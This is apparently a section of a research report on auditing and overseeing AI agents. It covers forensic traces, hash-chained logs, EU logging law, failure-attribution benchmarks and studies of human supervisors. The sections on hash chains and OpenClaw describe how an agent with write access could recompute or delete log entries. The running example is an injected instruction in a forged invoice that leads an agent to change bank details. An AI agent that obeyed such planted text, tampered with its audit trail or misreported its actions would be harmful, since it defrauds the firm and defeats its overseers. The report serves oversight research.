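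The researchers tested each tool separately and have not done a complete audit of a working system. Their results show that parts of the job are feasible, and independent tests would make those results more convincing.

### What investigators can recover from OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces it leaves on a computer. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, gave it a series of tasks, and saved a copy of the disk after each one. They then compared the copies to see which files each task had changed.

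| Files | What they contain | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, the model's reasoning where available, and tool calls with their results | OpenClaw renames a deleted transcript but keeps it on the disk |
| Settings and backups | The model, permissions and messaging channels | Backups preserve some earlier settings |
| Memory files | Facts the agent has saved about the user and its work | The agent or the user can change them |
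| Scheduled-task records | Planned jobs and the results of each run | OpenClaw adds each run to a history |
| Subagent list | Each subagent's task, start and end | Entries may disappear after an hour or less |
| Runtime logs | Events such as the start and end of a tool call | OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old, usually when it starts |

The transcripts are the richest source, but an investigator has to read them carefully because a subagent's transcript labels its instructions as coming from the "user", even when the main agent wrote them. If the bookkeeper's agents ran on OpenClaw, the transcript of the records subagent could seem to contain an order from the bookkeeper to change the account number. The investigator would have to follow the session identifiers back to the main agent to find out who wrote it.

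The runtime logs can help expose tampering. If a log contains a tool call that the transcript lacks, someone may have edited the transcript. The logs are short-lived, so an investigator who arrives two days later may be unable to make this comparison.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action into one of four classes. For the 14:07 change, they might apply like this:

| Class | When it would apply |
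|---|---|
| Directly instructed | The bookkeeper asked for this supplier's account number to be replaced |
| Interpretively derived | The bookkeeper asked the agent to "bring the supplier records up to date" |
| Autonomously initiated | The agent decided to make the change without a request |
| Indeterminate | The surviving files don't show why the agent made it |

The classes separate questions that a plain list of actions would mix together, but Gruber and Hilgert don't report how many actions they put in each class or whether two investigators would agree. The forged invoice also fits badly, because all four classes are about what the user asked for, and a stranger wrote the instruction in the invoice.

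Some evidence could not be recovered even in this controlled setting. OpenClaw builds the text it sends to the model from messages, memory files and settings, and it doesn't save the finished version. An investigator can partly rebuild that text from the transcript, which includes changes the agent made to its own files but not edits the user made to memory files by hand. For a computer-use agent, saved screenshots would fill much of this gap, because they are a large part of what the model sees.

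The record of the model's reasoning was also incomplete. Providers such as Anthropic and Google return summaries instead of the full reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research in which models' stated reasoning often omitted what had influenced their answers. A summary such as "the invoice gives a new account number" would be a useful lead, but an investigator should check it against the agent's actions.

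An investigator also can't reliably repeat the incident. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. If the records subagent behaved properly in a second run, that would be weak evidence that it had done so in the first. This variation also limits automated tools that try to find the step that caused an error.

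### A three-entry hash chain

OpenClaw's transcripts, like the trace files on the bookkeeper's computer, are ordinary files that the agent may be able to edit or delete, perhaps by accident while tidying a folder. An investigator has little reason to trust such a record if it is the only evidence of what the agent did.

A hash chain makes later changes easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

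h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

With invented and shortened codes, a log might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05: orchestrator started records subagent | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:06: records subagent typed account ending 4471 | 7c1e | b920 |
| 3 | 14:07: records subagent clicked "Save" | b920 | 3fd8 |

If someone later changes "4471" to "8802", the code for entry 2 becomes, say, e5a6, which does not match the "b920" stored in entry 3. If the person then edits entry 3 to match, entry 3's own code changes too and is no longer 3fd8.

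This works only if somebody has kept "3fd8" where the person making the change can't reach it. Otherwise, they can recalculate every code and produce a chain with no errors. They could also delete entry 3, because the two remaining entries would still match each other. An agent that can write to the whole log can do either, so a hash chain stored beside the agent's other files adds little protection.

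Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0:** nothing reveals a change.
- **Level 1:** the system lets software add entries but not delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

Aegis reaches level 3. A signature needs a secret key, which must be kept out of the agent's reach for the same reason as the last code in the chain. A signature also can't rule out changes made before signing. If a firm signs its logs on Friday, the signature can't show that nobody changed Monday's entries on Wednesday.

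A hash chain protects an entry after it is written, whether or not the entry is true. If the records subagent falsely wrote "the bookkeeper approved the new account", the chain would preserve that sentence. The software that carries out the clicks should therefore write the entries, just as it assigns the trace identifiers. Even its entry for 14:07 would establish only that it sent a click, so the investigator should compare the entry with the website's own audit trail, which the agent's software doesn't control.

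### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Firms currently decide most of what an audit record contains, but some will soon have legal duties in Europe. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.

Article 12 doesn't require an agent identifier, a chain of delegation or protection against tampering. It specifies log contents in detail only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include when each use began and ended and which people checked the results. A developer could probably satisfy the article's wording with a log that didn't distinguish one subagent from another, although that log would be less useful for monitoring.

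The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to the appliedAI Institute, Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Copilot Studio keeps detailed logs for only seven days by default, so a customer who relied on them for a high-risk use would have to change the setting or keep copies elsewhere.

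None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. They had been due to start in August 2026, and the European Union gives late technical standards as one reason for changing the rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services.
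- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

The duties apply to an agent only if its use is high-risk, and operating a computer doesn't by itself make it so. A product sold to sort job applicants would probably qualify as high-risk, even if it worked entirely through a recruitment website. The bookkeeper's invoice agent probably wouldn't, so the firm could lose thousands to a forged invoice and have had no duty under these articles to keep a log.

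General-purpose agents are harder to classify because classification under the Act depends on the purpose the provider intends, as described in its instructions and advertising. If an employer uses a general office agent to reject applicants, the provider may not have intended that use or designed the logs for it.

### The cost of recording screens

A screenshot of the supplier's page could settle whether the agent misread the account number. It could also show a reviewer other suppliers' bank details, an open payroll file or a private message, exposing information about dozens of people who had nothing to do with the click being investigated.

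Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with EU privacy law's data minimisation principle, under which organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, hiding sensitive details and restricting access, but they haven't established which of these would preserve enough evidence. For example, if software blurred every account number to protect suppliers, the screenshot for 14:07 would lose its most important detail.

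Copilot Studio lets administrators leave screenshots out of the detailed logs, but the agent's transcript still contains them. A firm that wants to stop storing screenshots would have to deal with both the logs and the transcript.

Deciding who can access the records also involves a compromise between privacy and oversight. At the preview stage, only an agent's owner could open its saved screenshots and messages, according to Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*. This protects the people whose data is on the screen, but it's a problem if the owner is under investigation. For conversations with agents, Microsoft puts the user and agent identifiers in a central audit log and stores the text elsewhere, linked by a reference. More people can then search the log safely, but investigators can't read a conversation if its text has been deleted.

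Storage is easier to estimate. Microsoft doesn't give a size for its screenshots, so suppose that each is 500 kilobytes and that an agent takes one every five seconds for six hours a day:

| Record | One working day | Five working days | Six months (125 working days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots (500 KB each) | 2.16 GB | 10.8 GB | 270 GB |
| Text entries (1 KB each) | 4.3 MB | 22 MB | 540 MB |

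A small firm could afford this for one agent, but a company with 1,000 agents would have 270 terabytes of screenshots and 540 gigabytes of text after six months. Copilot Studio also counts its logs against a customer's available storage, with screenshots using file storage.

The firm could keep the text records for as long as a supplier might take to complain, and delete most screenshots after a few weeks unless someone reports a problem. Screenshots from just before and after a change to bank details are worth keeping longer, since there are few of them and a mistake would be expensive. The firm should also keep the documents its agents read. Otherwise it would have a screenshot of the records subagent clicking "Save" at 14:07 but no copy of the invoice the other subagent opened four minutes earlier.

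## Finding which agent caused a failure

A complete audit record can show which agent made every click without showing what caused a failure. Suppose that, before the 14:07 change, the supplier sent a genuine invoice with a new account number ending in 3816, but the invoice subagent misread the ending as 3876. The records subagent then entered 3876, as the orchestrator had told it to. The trace and the screenshots would both identify the records subagent as the one that made the change, although it made no mistake of its own. If the firm replaced it, the new subagent would enter the same wrong number.

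Inherited errors can account for a large share of failures. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which programming agents fix a series of bugs in one piece of software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt started from a correct copy, but only 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier attempts.

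### The decisive error

Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". Most look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines this error through a thought experiment in which everything before the step stays the same, the agent takes the ideal action instead, and the same agents continue from there.

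*ReCast* (2026) uses much the same definition. If τ̃ₜ is the run that follows a correction at step *t*, and Z is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the decisive error is:

t* = min { t : Z(τ̃ₜ) = 1 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. Here is how the definition applies to the misread invoice:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step alone have saved the run? |
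|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asked for the supplier's record to match the invoice | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Invoice subagent | Opened the right invoice | Nothing to correct |
| 3 | Invoice subagent | Reported 3876 instead of 3816 | Yes, because the records subagent would have entered 3816 |
| 4 | Records subagent | Typed 3876 | Yes, if it had typed 3816 |
| 5 | Records subagent | Clicked "Save" | No, because the old number would have stayed in the record |

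Steps 3 and 4 both pass the test. Step 3 is earlier, so t* is 3 and the invoice subagent is responsible. This seems fair, since the records subagent could not have known that it should type 3816. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) turns the same idea into a rule that assigns blame to the earliest step when an error spreads through data that agents pass along.

### Where the definition strains

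The answer depends on what counts as a correction. At step 1, the orchestrator could have told the records subagent to check the number against the invoice, which would also have prevented the failure. If that counts, the decisive error is at step 1 and the orchestrator is responsible. Whether step 1 was a mistake depends on how much checking the firm expects, and a reviewer can't determine that from the log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often have several reasonable explanations, and that most benchmarks accept only one, which makes models look worse at finding explanations than they are.

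Combinations of errors are harder for the definition to handle. Suppose the records subagent had also typed the wrong bank code. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave a wrong record, so the run would have no decisive error even though two agents made mistakes. Now suppose the bank code was right, but the records subagent had skipped a check that would have caught the misreading. Correcting either error would have prevented the failure, but the definition would identify only the misreading, so the firm might never fix the skipped check.

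*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) can divide the blame using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each correction adds across every possible order of corrections. In both examples, each error would get half the blame. The evidence for the method so far comes from synthetic cases.

A correction can also change the steps that follow it. Given the right number, the records subagent might open a different page, run into a pop-up and fail differently. The same agents might succeed on a second attempt without any correction, so researchers need to compare success rates with and without the correction over several re-runs.

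### The Who&When benchmark

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the agents behind 126 of the logs, and the other 58 came from a system that people designed. Experts read each log and judged which agent was responsible and which step was decisive, without re-running anything.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of asking a language model for the same answer:

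- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains.

The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. In the invoice example, a model that chose step 2 would have the wrong step but the right agent. Choosing one of the three agents at random would give the right answer a third of the time.

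Later systems improved on these results. *AgenTracer* presents a small model trained on failures labelled by replaying runs and inserting faults. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

Newer general-purpose models still miss many errors. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2% of failed runs, while the best method that used only the run's structure found it in 21.1%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests.

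### High scores without reading the log

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that a rule can score well without reading the run. On three sets of failures from τ-bench, a customer-service test, always naming the last step as the error was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Many of those agents had given up, and the labels put the error at the point where they stopped.

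The same kind of rule works less well on Who&When, but it still beats some published results. On the system that people designed, always naming the last step scored 12%, while the benchmark's own best step accuracy was 8.8%. On the other part, always naming the first step scores 15.9% and published methods range from 12.5% to 51.6%, so the best methods show real skill but the weakest does worse than the rule.

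Naagarajan and Streif also checked how often a failure includes a step that makes success impossible. Replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of one model's 596 τ-bench failures (11.1%). Across all the agents and benchmarks they examined, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. This test is stricter than the usual definition. The misread account number wouldn't pass, because someone can still correct the record before the payment goes out.

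Some researchers avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and inserted an error there, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. But inserted errors can leave marks that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

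Models trained on those labels learned to rely on the same mark. They scored at least 99.7% but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

On a different benchmark, Xu and Gao compared inserted errors with mistakes that agents had made on their own. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Scores on inserted errors are therefore a poor guide for a firm that wants to trace its agents' ordinary mistakes.

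### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay can test a suggested cause directly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock through structured tools. They collected 62 runs that had failed in a repeatable way and asked 13 models to repair them:

1. The model reads the failed run and proposes one new action at one step.
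2. The software restores the office to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action.
3. The original agent continues on its own, and the software repeats this five times.
4. As a control, the software does the same with the agent's original action.
5. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

The control matters because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the software restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing. In one run, several models rewrote an email to a customer at step 43. The agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five with its original email, so those models scored 80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier and scored −60, because the agent never succeeded with the new refund but succeeded three times out of five with the original.

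Grok 4.7 had the highest average, 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair, perhaps because they contained several independent mistakes.

Canale and Soulis give full credit for any repair that works, even if it comes long after the original mistake. In the invoice example, correcting the typing at step 4 could score as highly as correcting the misreading at step 3. A high score therefore shows that a model can find a useful place to intervene, but not that it would identify the agent at fault. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

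Replay also depends on an accurate copy of the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of 24 test states and found that the copies always behaved like one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when the tools failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and restoring it removed the differences. These differences had never changed the final result, but the tests used a fixed script, so a model might react differently.

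The bookkeeper's firm would have a harder time, because it can't return another company's website to its state at 14:02. It could replay the run on a practice copy of the accounts with the same invoice, but the model provider may have updated the model since the failure.

### A test on computer-use agents

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 204 failed runs by agents that click and type, collected from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Two people separately marked the step where each failure began, and they agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of runs before discussing the rest.

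The researchers' tool, CUADebugger, chooses which steps to inspect and compares the screenshots before and after each one. As a baseline, the same model read the run in a single pass. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 144 failures by Claude 4.5 Sonnet:

| Result | Single pass | CUADebugger |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Within two steps | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Exact step and detailed type of error | 11.1% | 19.4% |

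The two methods also received different screenshots, so choosing which steps to inspect may not explain the whole gain. On failures by two other agents, the tool sometimes did worse than the baseline, although there were only 30 runs for each agent.

Zhang and colleagues then restarted the 144 runs just before the error. The agent succeeded in 13.9% of them when it had only the history, 28.5% when it also had a diagnosis from the tool, and 31.9% with a person's diagnosis. The comparison is rough because the prompts and some of the restart points differed. Still, the tool's diagnoses seem to have been nearly as useful as a person's, even though the tool usually missed the exact step.

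With the tool's diagnosis, the agent avoided its original mistake in 65 runs but made a new critical mistake in 40 of those runs.

Each run had only one agent, so the test doesn't show how well the tool would choose between the invoice subagent and the records subagent. The models are also older than those in *CatchBench*, and current ones might do better.

### Directing a reviewer or assigning blame

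These tools are accurate enough to suggest where a person should look first. The Claude runs in *CUADebug* could last up to 50 steps. A reviewer who checked the step CUADebugger named and the two steps on each side of it, at most five in total, would have found the cause in about 48% of the failures. If the suggestion was wrong, the reviewer would have lost a few minutes and could have kept reading.

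A monitor could also help choose which runs to review, but most of its alerts would be false. Naagarajan and Streif set theirs so that it wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs failed, only a quarter of the alerts would point to real failures, and if 1% failed, only 6% would. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace human review.

Assigning responsibility automatically would require tools that are much more accurate and consistent. Suppose the two companies that supply the bookkeeper's agents agreed to use a tool to determine which of them paid for a loss. At the 53.5% accuracy reported for Who&When, the tool would identify the wrong agent almost half the time. It might also give a different answer if asked again. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

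Broader questions are easier to automate. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested a system that classified the sources of failures on a software engineering benchmark, including defects in the tasks themselves. Its best version had an agreement score of 0.833 with people, compared with 0.929 between people, where 1 is perfect agreement. A firm could use a similar system to separate agents' mistakes from website faults, then have a person investigate the mistakes.

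Pakhomov and Nijkamp want any claim that something in an agent's history caused a failure to be backed by a replay, or by a method validated with replays. For the misread invoice, a person could find the error more simply by comparing the account number at each handover. The invoice has 3816 and the invoice subagent's report has 3876, so the number changed between the two. This check takes about a minute if the firm has kept both the invoice and the messages between its agents.

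## What attribution lets a supervising person do

Besides finding where an error began, the bookkeeper supervising an agent may have to notice that something is wrong, approve or refuse an action, stop the agent, undo its work, take away its access and prevent a repeat.

Some oversight happens before the agent has done anything. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw software agents by setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result.

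### The identity each act needs

Suppose again that a forged invoice led the records subagent to change a supplier's bank details at 14:07. Each act of oversight depends on a different identity:

| Act | What the bookkeeper has to identify | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether a person or an agent made the change | An agent's change under the bookkeeper's login looks like the bookkeeper's own |
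| Approving | The session that is asking, and a principal with the authority to agree | The bookkeeper may be allowed to enter invoices but not to accept new bank details |
| Stopping | The session, its orchestrator and any other subagents | The orchestrator could start another subagent on the same job |
| Undoing | Nobody for a single change, but the session for all its other changes | The website's log has the old details, but the agent may have altered other suppliers too |
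| Revoking access | The account or credential the agent used, and who else uses it | Blocking a shared login stops everyone who depends on it |
| Preventing a repeat | The subagent that introduced the error, and what it had read | The invoice subagent might believe the next forged invoice as well |

Approval depends on the principal more than the other supervisory acts do. According to Microsoft, when its computer-use agent needs confirmation, it asks the person the customer chose in its settings. This setting determines who receives the request, but not whether that person is entitled to grant it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much oversight each kind of action needs, with a preview or explicit approval for the most serious ones.

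A firm shouldn't leave each employee to decide which operations to delegate to an AI agent. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Deja and colleagues (2026) studied 73 people who managed website content by hand, through an AI assistant or with a choice of both. The type of operation, such as reading or deleting an entry, had no significant effect on whether people delegated it. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in delegation. Some bookkeepers would probably delegate changes to bank details as readily as a search.

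The bookkeeper can easily undo a single change if they know about it. But if the records subagent updated 12 suppliers that afternoon while the bookkeeper corrected five others, the website's log would show 17 changes by the same user, and reversing them all would also remove the bookkeeper's corrections. With a session identifier on each entry, the bookkeeper could check just the subagent's 12 changes.

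### Stopping the wrong session

At 14:08 the bookkeeper notices the new bank details, suspects the second company's agent because it sometimes edits suppliers to match bank statements, and stops that agent. The records subagent keeps working through its list, and at 14:12 it enters details from another forged invoice. By then the bookkeeper may be less watchful because the problem seems solved.

If the bookkeeper knows nothing about which of the four sessions made the change, a guess has a three-in-four chance of being wrong. Stopping all four avoids the guess, and is the better choice when the agent could do more harm during the search than interrupting the others would. If finding the right session takes ten minutes and the agent can alter one supplier a minute, the firm could have ten more records to repair, which would normally take longer than restarting two or three harmless sessions.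 Stopping all four also makes sense if the agents share files or messages, because the forged instruction may have reached several of them.

The choice is harder when interrupting the agent could itself do damage. If the second company's agent were stopped halfway through a batch of payments, nobody would know which had gone out. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that a stop control must handle actions already in progress. The software might abort at once or finish the current step, and it may need a safe way to reverse recent work. A pause would often suit the bookkeeper better than a shutdown, which can also destroy the last few seconds of a trace.

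Attribution is still useful after the bookkeeper has stopped all the agents, because the firm has to decide which ones to restart. Without attribution, the firm must either keep all of them off or risk restarting the one that caused the trouble.

### Taking over and handing back

A person can take control of the page and do a step by hand instead of stopping the agent. Suppose the bookkeeper pauses the records subagent, restores the old account number and lets the subagent continue. The subagent still has the forged number in its instructions, so it may treat the restored number as an error and change it back to the forged one.

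*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes CowPilot, which lets a person take over a web task and includes the person's actions in the agent's history when the agent resumes. The paper itself examines people who edit a piece of work while an agent is still working on it. Sometimes they expect the agent to adopt their edits, and sometimes to carry on independently or leave part of the task to them. The agent can't choose correctly between these responses unless its software distinguishes the person's edits from its own.

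The audit record needs to mark these handovers too. Otherwise an investigator who knows that the records subagent had the page open from 14:05 to 14:20 might attribute the bookkeeper's repair to the subagent.

### What pilots lost track of

People had trouble keeping track of automation long before AI agents existed. Aviation researchers use the term "mode confusion" for one form of this problem, in which the crew believes the aircraft's automatic systems are in one mode when they are in another.

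Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated mission with events that tested their understanding of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots didn't realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines' thrust, so they didn't disconnect it. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four was just following standard procedure. Some of the pilots who made the mistake could describe the settings accurately afterwards, so they had the knowledge but didn't apply it in time.

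The pilots also had trouble knowing how to stop the automation. In another event, they had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do this, and 14 thought they could use at least one inappropriate method, which could have delayed them. A bookkeeper with agents from two companies could make a similar mistake by using one product's stop command on the other.

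Sarter and Woods also warn that tracking a system becomes harder when several people can give it commands without everyone's consent. The problem is worse on the bookkeeper's desktop, where software gives most of the commands. The comparison is limited, though, because pilots are trained on their equipment and have minutes or seconds to respond, while the bookkeeper has no such training but may have days before the payment goes out.

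As one remedy, Sarter and Woods suggest displaying the automation's recent and expected behaviour. They also suggest signalling a change of mode by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy. A short sound when a different agent takes control might likewise alert a bookkeeper who is looking at another window.

### Errors that supervisors miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on computer-use agents. It reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows an agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots of its browser.

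In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. People and agents together got one of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. Six times in the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to the basket, but only two had been added.

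The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

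For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original:

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements about the agent's answer | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger, but its size is very uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The researchers suspect the rows of green ticks may have reassured people even when a tick was wrong.

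*AgentGUI* (2026) also reports that eight people answered questions about agents' runs in an average of 90 seconds with a new interface and 145 seconds with an existing one. The questions included what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. These results show that a better display helps people look things up, which would be useful after an incident, but they don't show that it helps people intervene during one.

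In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but did much less to improve people's chances of correcting such an action once it was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

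Supervising an agent can also protect people from dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices such as accepting hidden terms. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for a dark pattern when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. However, while supervising, they were less aware of the dark patterns, had a heavier mental workload and felt less in control. The interface divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions.

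### Confidence and warranted trust

A supervisor's trust in an agent is warranted when they have good evidence that it is reliable at the work in question. A supervisor can feel very confident with little such evidence, or have strong evidence and still feel unsure.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured this gap with 36 people who used a programming agent. Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

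Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others. Programming skill helped participants fix defects, but experience with AI agents didn't.

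A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the test needs repeating. If the result holds up, a bookkeeper who has just caught one agent's error may check the next invoice closely but go back to skimming with the one after that.

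Attribution can give people better evidence about which agent deserves trust, though it can't make them look more carefully. Suppose the first company's agent makes nine mistakes in 100 changes and the second company's makes one in 100. If both work under the bookkeeper's name, the bookkeeper sees ten mistakes in 200 changes, or 5%, which is too low for the first agent and too high for the second. Separate records would let the bookkeeper check the first agent's work more often and spend less time on the second's.

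A name could also increase people's trust in an agent without providing any evidence that it is reliable. If a firm called a subagent "Verified records assistant", people might check its work less, whatever its error rate.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to do it. One remedy it lists is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The bookkeeper could type the last four digits of the account number from the invoice before seeing the number the agent proposes. This would catch a number the agent misread, but not a forged invoice.

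### Will people ignore the labels?

A supervisor who already skips most of what an agent displays may have little use for another label. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described skipping agents' written reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too much time or attention. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had similar complaints about Magentic-UI's log.

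This is a good argument against putting every identifier on the screen, but a weaker one against showing a short name when someone has to make a decision. "Records subagent has requested a change to this supplier's bank details" takes a second or two to read, and the bookkeeper needs the name to know which agent to stop. The session number, tool call and full chain of delegation can stay in the record until someone needs them.

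Names may become more useful as the number of agents grows. Lee (2026), in *Agentic Social Affordance Framework (ASAF)*, uses estimates of working memory capacity to propose that distinct roles and identities become important to supervisors at about four to seven agents. The bookkeeper's four sessions would be at the bottom of that range. Lee presents this as a theory to test and reports no experiment.

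Labels can also affect agents that can see them. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents exchanged messages to elect a leader. When each agent had a visible label naming its model family, the agents formed factions by family. They also formed factions by colour when the labels were arbitrary colours, and when the researchers gave agents the wrong family names, the factions mostly followed the false labels. A firm can avoid this by showing the labels only to people, since the software that displays a name on the bookkeeper's screen doesn't have to put it in any agent's instructions.

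### Who gets the blame

Naming the agent could make it too easy to blame the agent alone. A supplier that loses money might be told that "the records subagent made an error", as if that settled the matter. But the subagent can't pay compensation, and the developer or the firm chose to have it work without a check on new bank details.

A person can also take the blame for a system's failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with the press coverage. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people may attribute an action to someone who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an ethnography organisation, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest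 human operator.

A manager who reads only the website's log would blame the bookkeeper for the subagent's click at 14:07. Better attribution would protect the bookkeeper, because the manager could correct the mistake by reading the agent's trace.

Attribution could also make things worse for the bookkeeper. Suppose the record shows that the bookkeeper pressed "Approve" at 14:06, after 40 similar requests that day, on a prompt that didn't show the old account number. The firm would have accurate evidence of a human decision and might not investigate further.

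A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, offers a fairer way to judge such an approval. It identifies four parts of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing its actions sufficiently, having meaningful control over it, and intervening in time. If the prompt hid the old number, the bookkeeper couldn't sufficiently observe what the system was doing and could hardly have intervened in time. The primer also argues against treating oversight as an individual user's burden.

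The record should therefore include what the approver could see, how many requests had come before, and who designed the approval step. It should also name the firm that deployed the agent and the company that built it. A manager or a court may not read the whole record, but these details make it harder to consider only the first person or agent named.

### An experiment on agent labels

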